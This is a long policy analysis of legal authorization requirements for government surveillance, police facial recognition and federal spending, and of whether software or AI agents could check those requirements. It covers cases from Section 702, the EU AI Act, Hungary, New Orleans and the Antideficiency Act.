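The surveillance court addressed filters again in a secret opinion of March 17, 2026. The public knows about the opinion only from press reports, which IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* summarizes. The court reportedly held that narrowing results to one American's messages counts as a search for that person, and ordered the government to rebuild the filters. It still approved another year of collection. The Justice Department reportedly appealed, but no result is public.

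It isn't clear how this fits with the 2025 repair. The court may have rejected the FBI's rebuilt filter, or it may have meant other tools. Homeland Security Newswire says that the CIA and the National Security Agency also used filters in this way. The opinion would probably settle the question, but the government had not released it by October 27, which was 44 days after the legal deadline for publishing the opinion or a summary. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded its release and asked for an explanation by November 6. In a fact sheet dated eight days after the ruling, the government advertised 98.9% compliance and did not mention the court's findings.

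AI agents could make the same gap much wider. The FBI's procedures define a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve Section 702 information. An AI agent told to summarize a foreign target's correspondence might describe everything an American wrote to him without anyone entering the American's name. A mandate that required the authorization check only for searches by name would miss this. The mandate would have to cover any step that singles out a person's information, and the drafters would need to update it as the tools changed.

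### Whether a judge should approve each search

For almost two decades, some lawmakers in both parties have wanted the government to get a court's approval before it searches for an American's messages. They argue that the government would need a warrant to get those messages from the American's email provider, and that collecting them from the foreigner's side of the conversation should not remove that protection. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, quoted in Reason, says that calling the collection of Americans' messages "incidental" is misleading because it is predictable and valuable to the government.

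In December 2024 a federal trial judge in New York ruled that warrantless searches of Section 702 data in the case of Agron Hasbajrami were unconstitutional, as Common Dreams' *Boosting Reform Calls, Judge Finds FISA Section 702 Backdoor Searches Unconstitutional* reports. Hasbajrami, a US resident, had pleaded guilty to attempting to support a terrorist group and later learned that some of the evidence came from Section 702. In 2019 an appeals court held that searching the data is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment from collecting it. The 2024 ruling is only one trial court's view, and the government can answer that three appeals courts have upheld collecting Americans' messages without a warrant, though whether a later search needs a warrant is a different question.

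Intelligence officials say a warrant requirement would make the program less useful and endanger national security. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Congress that officials should not need a separate warrant for information they have already lawfully collected. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reports that US-person queries have helped avert threats to life and critical infrastructure, but the public version of its summary gives no details.

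The best argument against requiring a warrant may be that searches for victims could fail the standard of proof. The agent in the earlier example wants to know whether hackers have compromised a power company, and the engineer may be their victim. There may be no probable cause to suspect her of anything, so a judge would have to refuse the warrant unless Congress wrote an exception for victims or chose a lower standard. The number of searches is a weaker objection than it used to be, because it has fallen from almost three million in a year, which no court could have reviewed, to 7,413, or about 20 a day.

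Software could also verify a warrant more easily, because it could check the court's records instead of relying on the agent's statement.

An amendment to require a warrant failed in the House on a 212–212 tie in 2024, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026). House leaders blocked another vote on a warrant requirement in April 2026.

### The law lapses and the collection continues

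The 2024 act renewed Section 702 for only two years, so that dispute became one over whether the program would continue. In April 2026 the House rejected both a five-year renewal and the 18-month renewal that President Trump wanted. Congress passed a ten-day extension and then a 45-day one, which the House approved by 261 votes to 111. Between the two extensions, the House approved a compromise that had no warrant requirement but would have made agents send a written justification for each search to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, with up to five years in prison for intentional misuse. KIOS reports that the compromise had no chance in the Senate because House Republicans had attached a ban on a government digital currency.

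On June 11 the House voted 218 to 198 against another short extension of Section 702, which lapsed on June 12. Democrats had refused to support the extension while Bill Pulte, a housing official, was acting Director of National Intelligence.

The surveillance continued after the lapse because the law allows collection until the court's yearly approval runs out. The March 2026 ruling that reportedly criticized the filters also authorized the program until March 2027. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), companies still have a legal duty to hand over data. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported that some phone companies had warned before the lapse that they might stop cooperating for fear of lawsuits.

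In November, the Attorney General and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. Trump has said he opposes renewal unless Congress also passes his elections bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds wants to attach Section 702 to the annual defense bill before the new Congress arrives. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, which makes a warrant requirement more likely. Jim Himes, who supports the program and is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants Congress to act before January because he expects "a very different 702" afterwards.

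An account published on December 4 still described the law as lapsed. Its latest information on the defense bill was from November 18, when it was undecided whether the bill would include Section 702. Without a renewal, the authority to collect will expire in March 2027.

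## Prior authorization for police facial recognition in Europe and in US states

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires police to get approval from a court or an independent authority each time they want to scan the faces in a crowd. This rule is stricter than the one for the FBI, which can search Section 702 data for an American's name without asking a judge. Few laws in force come closer to an authorization mandate, since the Act names both a kind of AI system and the approval that officials must get before using it. But it places the duty on the police rather than on the AI system, as do similar laws in some US states.

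### Live facial recognition in the EU

Article 5 of the Act bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions. Remote biometric identification means recognizing people at a distance, for instance by comparing their faces with a database. Every part of that description has to apply before the ban does, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains:

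- **Remote identification.** The system must pick out who someone is. Unlocking a phone with your face doesn't count, because the phone only verifies that you are its owner.
- **Real time.** This includes any processing "without significant delay," so police can't escape the ban by adding a short pause.
- **A publicly accessible space.** A place can qualify even if it is privately owned or limits who may enter.
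- **A law enforcement purpose.** A shop that scans for thieves on its own behalf falls under other rules.

The ban took effect on February 2, 2025. It covers only the use of such systems, so companies may still sell them to police.

Police may use live identification for three purposes. The first is to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety. The third is to find a suspect in a crime on the Act's list of serious offenses, if the maximum sentence for that crime under national law is at least four years in prison.

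Suppose police want to find a murder suspect who they think will pass through a railway station. Murder is on the list, but the police must still meet four preconditions before they turn on the software.

1. **A national law.** The EU rule doesn't authorize anything by itself. The country must have passed a law that permits live identification, says which of the three purposes and which crimes it covers, and names the authority that approves each use.
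2. **An impact assessment.** The police must describe how, how long and how often they will use the system, whom it will affect, what could go wrong, and how people will supervise it.
3. **Registration.** The police must enter the system in an EU database. In urgent cases they can do this shortly after they start, according to the text in *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices*.
4. **Approval of this use.** A court or an independent administrative authority must grant a reasoned request, except that in an emergency the police can ask afterwards.

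The approval has to be "express and specific," according to the European Commission's *Recital 35*, so a general permit to scan the station all year would not be enough. It must also limit where and when police use the system. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They have to weigh the harm that might follow if they didn't use it and the consequences for the rights of everyone whose face it scans, according to the text reproduced by Prighter, a company that advises on EU data law.

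The police can't arrest someone based only on a match from the software. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, two competent people must separately confirm the match. The police must also notify two regulators of each use.

Software could check much of this, including whether a registration number exists. An approval could be a signed file that names the suspect, the station and the hours, and the cameras could be set not to compare any face without one. However, Article 5 doesn't require police to connect the approval to the software.

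### Countries and agencies outside the rule

Each country writes its own enabling law, so the same search may be legal in only some member states. The Future of Privacy Forum expects practice to vary between countries, partly because they define serious crimes differently. A country that passes no such law keeps the full ban, so police who want to use the technology must first persuade their parliament to allow it.

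According to the Act's recitals, its rules on police use of remote biometric identification do not bind Denmark, and they bind Ireland only where Ireland has joined the relevant EU rules on police and judicial cooperation. This is because the EU based the rules on its powers over data protection, and under the EU treaties Denmark and Ireland do not take part in all EU law on policing.

The Act leaves a larger gap for national security. It does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whatever kind of body uses them. An intelligence service could therefore scan the same station without any approval under the Act, although national law might require one. Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, the Act would apply if the police borrowed that system to look for their murder suspect. But the agency that decides what counts as national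 security is often the one that wants to avoid the rule, and secrecy may keep anyone else from contesting its decision.

### Searches of recorded footage

The rules are looser when police run a face from old footage through a database. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that live systems capture and compare faces as people walk by, while later searches use existing material, such as security camera recordings. Article 26(10) of the AI Act covers these later searches.

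| | Live identification | Recorded footage |
|---|---|---|
| National enabling law | Required | The Act doesn't require one |
| Crimes | Listed serious crimes, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any specific criminal offense |
| Approval | For each use | For a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person, but not to identify a potential suspect for the first time |
| Who approves | A court or an independent administrative authority | A court, or an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to court review |
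| Records | Notice of each use to two regulators | An entry in the police file and an annual report |
| Start date | February 2, 2025 | December 2, 2027, and as late as August 2, 2030 for some existing systems |

The exemption for first identifications is probably the most important difference. If a camera films an unknown man breaking a shop window, a detective might run the image through a database of faces to find his name. This looks like the "initial identification of a potential suspect," in the words of the European Commission's *Article 26*, so the detective would need no approval. The police would need approval once they had a suspect and wanted to find him in other recordings. Many police searches start with an unknown face, and the exemption could cover most of them.

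The exemption applies only if the identification rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offense. The Act also bans untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. If the authority refuses a request, the police must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search. Member states may pass stricter laws.

None of Article 26(10) applies yet. *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), from KAN, a German body that works on safety standards, gives the original timetable, under which most of the Act was to apply from August 2, 2026. Days before that date, a package of amendments called the Omnibus took effect. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, these duties now start on December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned.

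Older systems may have even longer to comply. Under the amended Act, the rules for high-risk systems apply to a system already in use before the new start date only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A police force that installs a face search program in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore search recordings for almost three years after the start date without the approval that Article 26(10) requires. It would still have to follow EU data protection law for police, which allows them to process biometric data only where strictly necessary.

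The Omnibus left the ban on live identification unchanged but delayed the design rules for high-risk systems, including the article that requires two people to confirm a match.

### The dispute over Hungary

Hungary's parliament tested these distinctions almost as soon as the ban took effect. On March 18, 2025, it amended three laws, on assemblies, petty offenses and facial recognition. The changes effectively banned Pride marches, made attending a banned march a petty offense, and let police use facial recognition to identify people who committed any petty offense, including jaywalking. Previously, according to Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY*, police could use it for a petty offense only if the offense carried a possible jail sentence. People who attended a banned march risked a fine of up to €500, eucrim's *Hungary* reports.

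Qubit's *A Tisza-kormány feladata lenne az arcfelismerő rendszerekről szóló törvény eltörlése* (2026) reports that Hungary first allowed facial recognition in 2016 for a much narrower purpose, against terrorists and international criminals. The system's database draws on photographs from identity cards, driving licenses, passports, and migration and criminal records, so it includes most Hungarians.

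Four civil liberties groups argued that Hungary's new law broke the AI Act. Their analysis, summarized in the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*, also relied on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, called the planned use of facial recognition a clear breach, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary to use FRT for LGBTQ surveillance*. A European Commission spokesperson said the Commission would not hesitate to act to uphold EU law, as heise online's *Pride parades* reported.

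The argument depends heavily on whether the Hungarian system works in real time. *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary*, from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, calls it "near real-time." If that is right, the ban applies, and no court could have approved the search, because attending a march is not on the list of serious crimes and does not carry four years in prison.

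If police instead film a march and look up the faces later, the AI Act offers much less protection. Article 26(10) would forbid a search with no link to a crime or a threat, but it does not apply yet, so marchers in 2025 would have had to rely on data protection law and the Charter.

Hungary could also argue that petty offenses aren't crimes, which would take the searches outside the Act's definition of law enforcement. This argument seems weak because the definition includes preventing threats to public security, and the EU's Court of Justice doesn't automatically accept a country's own classification of an offense. In a 2021 case about Latvian drivers, the court treated traffic offenses as criminal for data protection purposes.

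No court has settled any of this. Budapest Pride went ahead in June 2025 with an estimated 200,000 to 300,000 people. *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, from the European civil-society law center ECNL, reports that observers saw facial recognition vans there and at the later Pride in Pécs. Their presence doesn't prove that police scanned anyone. The authorities announced that they would not fine participants, but Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Hungary* notes that they opened a criminal investigation into Budapest's mayor.

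Máté Szabó of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union told a public meeting that the cameras had already made people aware that they might be identified later if they took part. The record turnout suggests that the threat deterred fewer people than its opponents feared, though nobody knows how many stayed home.

Viktor Orbán's government, which had passed the facial recognition law, lost the election of April 2026. That month the Court of Justice ruled against a 2021 Hungarian law restricting LGBTQ content. Police then allowed the 2026 Pride, according to Știrile ProTV's *Ungaria abrogă legea anti-LGBTIQ+ a lui Viktor Orban, condamnată de justiția europeană*. In October the new parliament removed the offending parts of the 2021 law. The court case did not concern facial recognition, though, and in early September the new government had still not changed the facial recognition law, Szabó told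 Qubit. Before the October vote, Human Rights Watch had warned that the bill left in place other provisions used to ban Pride, according to Metro Weekly's *Hungary Removes Anti-LGBTQ Provisions From Orbán-Era Law* (2026).

The case exposes a problem for anyone drafting an authorization mandate. A Hungarian statute permitted police to run these searches, so software that checked only Hungarian law would have approved a search for a petty offense. To block the search, the software would also have had to apply the AI Act and determine whether its own processing counted as real time.

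### Who can fine a police force

A company that breaks the ban in Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But each member state decides whether and how far regulators may fine public bodies, so a government that wants to scan protesters has some control over whether its own police can be fined for it.

National regulators would bring any such case. For police use of biometric systems, the Act assigns this role to data protection authorities or to bodies with similar guarantees of independence. The Omnibus gave new powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest AI models. According to the text on EUR-Lex, those powers apply to an organization using a system only if it also supplied the system or belongs to the same group as the supplier, so an ordinary police force would stay under national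 supervision.

The Commission can still sue a member state for breaking EU law. More than 40 organizations asked it to investigate Hungary, but ECNL wrote a year after the law passed that the use of facial recognition there remained unchallenged. A lawsuit against the state would also come too late for people deciding whether to attend a march next month.

### Four American states

The United States has no federal law like Article 5, and states differ on which searches need a judge's approval. The table describes four state laws as enacted. All four include some exception for emergencies or for finding people in danger.

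| State and year of enactment | Which search needs an order | Standard of proof | Who runs the search | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 2020 | Most searches that compare a face with a database | Reasonable grounds to believe that the result would be relevant and material to a criminal investigation | The motor vehicle registry, the State Police or the FBI, after a written request | The state publishes yearly totals |
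| Maine, 2021 | None | Police need probable cause to believe that the unidentified person committed a serious crime | The state motor vehicle bureau or the FBI | State agencies log requests |
| Washington, 2020 | Live identification, ongoing surveillance and persistent tracking | Probable cause for a warrant; relevance is enough for an order to find a missing person or identify a dead one | The agency that has the system | Agencies publish a report on each system; judges report on warrants |
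| Montana, 2023 | Searches for people in serious criminal cases | Probable cause | The police, or a body that searches for them | Agencies keep records for audits |

Massachusetts police generally need a court order to use facial recognition to identify an unknown suspect, a search that the EU exempts from prior authorization. The order is easier to get than a warrant. In 2022 a state commission recommended requiring a warrant based on probable cause.

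Washington's law is closer to the EU's. It is strict about live scanning, but a detective can look up a still image without going to court. Montana requires a warrant for still images too.

Maine requires police to have probable cause, but no judge has to agree that they do. A program checking for legal authority there would therefore have to rely on the officer's word or assess the evidence itself, whereas in Massachusetts or Montana it could look for an order in the court's records.

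Maine and Massachusetts have another safeguard because local police must send their searches to another agency. A clerk at the motor vehicle registry could check for authorization by refusing to run a search without seeing the order. This would work only if the clerk asked for the order, and a clerk who handles requests from the same detectives every week may stop asking.

Other states have limited police use of facial recognition without requiring a judge's approval. Maryland's law, which took effect in October 2024, allows police to use the technology only for listed crimes and bars them from arresting someone based on a match alone. Virginia, by contrast, relaxed its near-ban in 2022, a year after passing it.

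### Alerts from a private network in New Orleans

New Orleans has one of the best-documented failures. The city banned police facial recognition in 2020 and partly lifted the ban in 2022. The new ordinance let police use the technology to search for suspects in certain violent crimes but barred them from using it to monitor the public. Police had to send images to trained examiners at a state center and report their searches to the city council.

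Those reports suggested that New Orleans police rarely used facial recognition. Politico examined the requests from October 2022 to August 2023 and counted 15 completed searches. Nine produced no match, and three of the six matches were wrong.

*Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025), by MacMillan and Schaffer of The Washington Post, reported that officers had also been receiving live alerts since early 2023 from Project NOLA, a private nonprofit with more than 200 cameras that could recognize faces. Its software compared people on the street with a list of wanted suspects and alerted officers by phone when it found a match. The alerts played a part in dozens of arrests, but the police left those cases out of their reports to the city council.

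The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the automatic alerts in April 2025 while the department reviewed whether they complied with the ordinance. The council had to learn about the system from a newspaper. Supporters could say that the system found people whom the police already had good reason to arrest, which may be true but doesn't explain why the council wasn't told.

A check inside the police department's own software would not have stopped the alerts, because they came from software the department did not run. A mandate would have to cover results that officials receive from outside. The EU's definition partly does this, since it includes work that others do on behalf of the police. But Project NOLA ran its own cameras and might have argued that it was acting on its own behalf.

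### Asking another department to search

Police in cities with bans have also relied on facial recognition searches by other agencies. MacMillan reported in *These cities bar facial recognition tech. Police still found ways to access it* (2024) that San Francisco police had asked other agencies for at least five searches since the city's 2019 ban, none of which produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, had received results from at least 13 searches by a nearby department since the city's 2020 ban, and some of those searches seem to have found suspects.

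These numbers are small for two large cities, so the bans probably prevented many searches. However, the numbers are minimums based on the records reporters could get, and an officer who asks a colleague for a favor by phone may leave no record.

San Francisco had anticipated the problem, and its ordinance bars city departments from using both facial recognition and information that comes from it. This made the requests unlawful in San Francisco, but the ban did not apply to the neighboring department, which had no reason to refuse. An AI agent that handled such requests for the neighboring department would also need to check the law that binds the requesting officer. Otherwise, it could run a search that is lawful for the department and give the result to an officer who has no right to it.

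### Whether the software has to refuse

None of the laws described here requires the facial recognition software itself to block an unapproved search. They regulate police officers or agencies, and allow software that will compare any face someone submits.

The AI Act comes closest to regulating the software. From December 2027, its design rules will require remote biometric identification systems to log when each use starts and ends, which database they searched, which images led to a match, and who confirmed it. The log doesn't have to include the court's approval, so an inspector would have to find that elsewhere and compare the two, even though the software could easily be designed to require a case number before it starts.

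In Washington State, an agency that deploys facial recognition must already require the supplier to provide a technical interface through which others can test the software's accuracy. The legislature could require an authorization check in the same way. Before a live scan, the software would have to retrieve a warrant from the court and confirm that it covers that camera at that time.

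## Spending only what Congress has appropriated

The legal precondition best suited to software is whether an agency has money left for a purchase. An account's balance, its code and the date its money expires are already data, so a program can check them without interpreting a warrant or deciding who counts as a suspect. Federal law also requires agencies to have controls that keep spending within set limits. The law doesn't require software to run these controls, but accounting systems do much of the checking.

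Under the Constitution, no money may be "drawn from the Treasury, but in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law." In *Impoundment Control Act*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, calls this rule a key check on the other branches.

### Purpose, time and amount

An official who signs a contract creates an obligation, which is a legal commitment to pay. According to Graduate School USA, which trains government employees, every obligation has to pass three tests:

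- **Purpose.** Congress must have provided the money for this kind of expense.
- **Time.** The expense must meet a genuine need of the period for which the money is available.
- **Amount.** The account must have enough left to cover it.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, further limits how much an agency can commit by dividing appropriations into portions called apportionments. An agency that commits more than OMB has released breaks the law, even if its appropriation has plenty of money left.

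The Antideficiency Act bans officials from committing or spending more than an appropriation or apportionment allows, and from committing money before Congress has provided it. It also bans them from accepting unpaid work, except in certain emergencies. The Act descends from an 1870 law. *The White House has a shutdown escape hatch*, an MS NOW opinion column, says that before that law, departments made commitments without funding and dared Congress not to pay.

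A mistake about purpose or time doesn't always violate the Act. If another appropriation could properly have paid for the expense, the agency can move the charge there.

### A $4.2 million contract

Suppose that in early September a disaster agency tells an AI agent to sign a $4.2 million contract for television advertisements about hurricane safety. The agency's public information account has $3.9 million left, which expires on September 30.

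1. **Purpose:** Congress provided the money to inform the public about disasters, so the contract passes.
2. **Time:** The money is still available and the agency needs the advertisements this season, so the contract passes again.
3. **Amount:** The account is $300,000 short, so the agent must refuse.

The agent can decide without judging whether the advertisements are a good idea, but it needs a balance that already excludes money committed under signed contracts and not yet paid. It would have to refuse even if Congress seemed certain to provide more money in October, because the Act bans commitments made before an appropriation. The agency could cut the contract to $3.9 million or look for money it may lawfully transfer.

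Now suppose the account has $5 million left, but the advertisements mostly show the president giving speeches. The contract passes the amount test with $800,000 to spare and still carries the right account code. Those checks can't show whether the advertisements inform the public about disasters or promote the president, so someone has to decide.

A similar dispute reached the courts in 2026. In September, the Trump administration began airing television advertisements, paid for at least partly through a $20 million Department of Homeland Security contract. Some glorified the president, and opponents called the advertisements illegal propaganda, while the White House called them public service announcements. According to the Associated Press' *Judge declines long-term ban on Trump's taxpayer-funded ads* (2026), judges in two cases temporarily blocked some of the advertisements before the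 November elections. One judge later declined to order a longer ban because the elections were over and the opponents hadn't shown that they still faced urgent harm.

Checking whether an expense fits an appropriation's purpose is hard to automate, partly because Congress can't list every proper expense. GAO generally accepts an expense that Congress didn't name if it is reasonably related to the appropriation's purpose, no law forbids it, and no other appropriation covers it. An AI agent could compare contracts with past GAO decisions and send doubtful contracts to a lawyer. This might catch many mistakes, but the lawyer would still have to decide whether the doubtful contracts were proper.

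### Which document sets the limit

Even comparing an agency's spending with its appropriations can depend on a legal question. In 2025, the Department of Energy planned to spend $29.8 million on wind energy and $41.9 million on solar. Congress had provided $137 million for wind and $318 million for solar in 2024, and had continued those levels for 2025. The department also offered $146.5 million for geothermal energy, for which Congress had provided $118 million.

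GAO ruled in 2026 that the Energy Department had to follow the 2024 amounts in an explanatory statement, a document that accompanies a spending law. It said the department should report an Antideficiency Act violation if it had committed more than those amounts allowed. EIN Presswire's *GAO Investigation Requested by Murray, Kaptur Confirms Energy Department Illegally Steered Funding*, a press release from the lawmakers who requested the decision, quotes the ruling.

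Such documents don't always bind an agency. In *Department of Health and Human Services*, a decision about health research grants, GAO said that directions in a committee report have no legal force unless the appropriation incorporates them. Someone therefore has to specify which numbers are legally binding before a program can compare anything with them.

Whether money is available can depend on a single document. A 2025 spending law made certain emergency funds available only once the President had designated all of them as emergency spending. He designated only some, but the Justice Department, the Department of Housing and Urban Development and NASA spent money from those funds. In November 2026, GAO's *Application of the Antideficiency Act* concluded that they had violated the Act.

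Software could easily have compared the President's list with the one in the law, but it would first have needed a rule that treats a partial designation as no designation. Before GAO ruled, OMB or the agencies' own lawyers would probably have written the rule, and they might instead have chosen the reading that let the spending go ahead.

### Who vouches for a payment

When staff enter a contract in an agency's accounting system, the system can compare the contract's amount with the available balance. If the amount exceeds the balance, the system either rejects the contract or only displays a warning, depending on how the agency has set it up.

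When the bill arrives, a certifying official must take responsibility for the payment by vouching that the facts on the request are correct, the calculation is right, and the payment is legal under the appropriation. If the official is wrong, the government can demand the money from the official personally, although GAO can grant relief from this liability. The Treasury, which makes payments for most civilian agencies, checks that the request is in proper form and that an authorized official has certified it, but mostly relies on the certification for whether the payment is legal.

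Personal liability gives the official a reason to look for the contract and ask awkward questions. An AI agent has no money of its own, so a mandate that let it certify payments would have to hold someone else liable. It is unclear whether any agency already lets an AI agent commit or certify funds. A cautious agency could let an agent prepare the request and check the balance, then have a person certify the payment.

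The check also depends on who can change the software. In early 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort associated with Elon Musk, gained access to Treasury payment systems. A group of states sued, and a federal judge in New York temporarily restricted the access. Treasury officials told the court that the department had mistakenly given one staff member permission, for a short time, to alter a payment database he was only supposed to read. Someone with such permission might be able to bypass a spending check or stop payments that Congress had ordered.

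### Nine violations

An agency that violates the Antideficiency Act must report it to the President and Congress and send GAO a copy. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2026) summarizes nine such reports, which together cover about $6 billion. GAO did not audit them, and agencies may have missed other violations. The reports still give a good idea of what a program would have needed to prevent each violation.

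| What went wrong | Agency and amount | What a program would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Committed more than the account had | Army National Guard, $102 million; Board of Veterans Appeals, $372,876 | A current balance |
| Exceeded an apportionment, or never requested one | Export-Import Bank, $4.884 billion; Department of Agriculture, $951 million | OMB's limits as well as the balance |
| Skipped a required notice or approval | Department of Labor, $498,095; National Science Foundation, $38,667; Department of Agriculture, $2.6 million | A record of the notice or approval, and a correct description of the purchase |
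| Used expired money for new work | Defense Acquisition University, $4.9 million | The date of the new work, as well as the date of the original transfer |
| Recalled staff during a shutdown | Farm Service Agency, $53 million | A decision on whether an emergency exception applied |

The Army National Guard normally used software to track bonuses and retention payments. The system malfunctioned and was offline for much of 2021 and 2022, but local units continued to commit money. They overspent an account of about $9 billion by less than 1% each year, for a total of $102 million over the two years. A mandate should therefore require an AI agent to stop when it can't retrieve the balance, or at least pass the decision to a person.

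The Export-Import Bank had enough money in its appropriation for a $5 billion loan to a gas project in Mozambique. The bank had expected to approve the loan in fiscal year 2020, but its board did so at the end of fiscal year 2019, when OMB had not released enough funding. A program that checked only the appropriation would have approved the loan.

The smaller Department of Agriculture case resembles the FBI's problems with mislabeled searches. Staff bought vehicle tracking devices without treating them as information technology, so they didn't get the approval the law requires for technology purchases above $25,000. A program that relied only on staff to say whether a purchase was information technology would have missed the error too.

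The reports also took years. The Department of Labor reported a 2017 violation in October 2024. The Farm Service Agency case dates from the 2018–2019 shutdown. GAO ruled on it in 2020, and the Department of Agriculture reported it in January 2025.

### Penalties in practice

Officials who violate the Antideficiency Act risk suspension without pay or removal from office. A knowing and willful violation is also a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison. No official appears to have ever been prosecuted under the Act.

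Seven of the nine reports said that nobody had broken the law knowingly or willfully. The only discipline they described was verbal counseling for the official responsible for the Army National Guard's overspending. The sender of an email is easier to identify than the person responsible for a failed computer system. According to GAO, the Consumer Product Safety Commission suspended an employee for three days for sending six work emails while on furlough.

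This record suggests that the threat of prison does little to prevent violations. Where the Act succeeds, it probably does so because budget staff take it seriously and accounting systems stop some mistakes. Software could help most with the mistakes, since an agent that refuses to sign prevents them without anyone having to find a culprit later.

### Spending during shutdowns

If Congress doesn't renew annual appropriations in time, agencies that depend on them have to stop most work. Much of the government shut down this way for 43 days in late 2025, and the Department of Homeland Security had a 76-day shutdown in 2026, according to NerdWallet's *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown*. Current funding expires on December 11, 2026. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that another temporary extension is the most likely way to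 avoid a further lapse.

A program that finds no available appropriation would block the spending, but officials would still have an incentive to look for any money left in other accounts. In October 2025, the White House planned to pay troops with about $8 billion from military research funds. MS NOW argued that this was probably illegal, partly because the latest defense spending law allowed only about $6 billion in transfers between accounts.

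An agent could compare those two figures instantly. It would be harder to determine whether some other law permitted the payments. President Trump also signed an order authorizing the Secretary of Defense to cover military pay with any appropriated funds still available in fiscal year 2026. An agent that accepted the order as sufficient authority would have paid the troops, but one that required an act of Congress would have had to decide whether the President had exceeded his powers.

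### Money that the government refuses to spend

A check against overspending doesn't make the government spend the money Congress has approved. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits how far the President can delay or cancel that spending. He may ask Congress to cancel funds, and he may withhold them for 45 days of continuous session while it considers the request. If Congress doesn't agree in that time, he must make the money available.

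Trump has used the end of the fiscal year to get around this limit. In 2025 he withheld $4.9 billion in foreign aid until the money expired. The Supreme Court let him do so in a brief order, which said the administration had made a "sufficient showing" that the 1974 law didn't allow the lawsuit. The Court added that this was not a final ruling.

On September 25, 2026, President Trump again tried to cancel funding, this time about $810 million from 11 accounts. The fiscal year had five days left, and the House was in recess until after the elections. Four days later, GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* concluded that the President may not withhold money past its expiry date. White House officials argue that the law doesn't expressly ban such "pocket rescissions" and say that GAO's views don't bind them, according to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says*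 (2026). Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026) reports that states and others have sued over the cancellation.

This case is a problem for an authorization mandate because OMB withheld the money by changing the apportionments. An AI agent asked to sign one of the affected grants would have refused because OMB had released no money for it. The check would have helped enforce a decision that GAO considers illegal. The agent could have reported that Congress had provided the money, but signing the grant would have violated the Antideficiency Act.

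An agency can also withhold money without blocking any transaction. The Department of Health and Human Services dismissed the staff who awarded grants at its health research agency, which then awarded fewer grants. GAO ruled in October 2026 that this illegally withheld money, $78 million according to Common Dreams' *Trump Illegally Withheld Lifesaving Health Research Funds*. Axios (2025) reported that officials at the National Institutes of Health stopped publishing notices of the meetings that review grants, which further reduced the number of awards. In cases like these, an agent that checks contracts and payments would have had no transaction to check.

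Software could look for accounts with slow spending, but slow spending isn't always illegal. Of ten recent decisions that GAO lists, four found violations, four found none, and two found some of each. One of the lawful delays involved water recycling grants. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, the Department of the Interior restarted payments after about a month, said it would distribute the rest as directed, and missed no legal deadline. Software could have measured the delay, but GAO also considered the department's reasons and the discretion Congress had given it.

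GAO can sue to force the release of funds but called this a "last resort" in a statement to MeriTalk. Other lawsuits have had some success. In September 2026, judges ruled against the administration over canceled teacher-training grants and withheld education research money (Lieberman, 2026, *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule*).

Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* reports that Representative Brendan Boyle has proposed requiring OMB to release funds at least 90 days before they expire. Software could check compliance by comparing release dates with expiry dates, without judging anyone's motives. The rule wouldn't make an agency award the grants, but it would leave time for Congress or a court to act. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) predicts that the incoming Democratic leaders of the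 appropriations committees will insist on limits on pocket rescissions. Those limits would still need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

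## The ban on using the US military to enforce civilian law

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the US armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. This rule would be much harder for software to apply than a spending limit, because people often dispute whether soldiers are enforcing the law and whether the president has validly invoked an exception.

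The Posse Comitatus Act is one sentence long. It applies to anyone who "willfully uses" any part of the armed forces "as a posse comitatus or otherwise to execute the laws," and the maximum prison term is two years. A posse comitatus is the group of civilians a sheriff could summon to help catch a criminal.

### From Southern polling places to the whole military

After the Civil War, federal troops stayed in the South and enforced federal law, including former slaves' right to vote. During the 1876 presidential election, soldiers stood near polling places in Florida, South Carolina and Louisiana. The Republican candidate, Rutherford Hayes, won narrowly after disputed results in those three states, and Southern Democrats set out to remove the troops.

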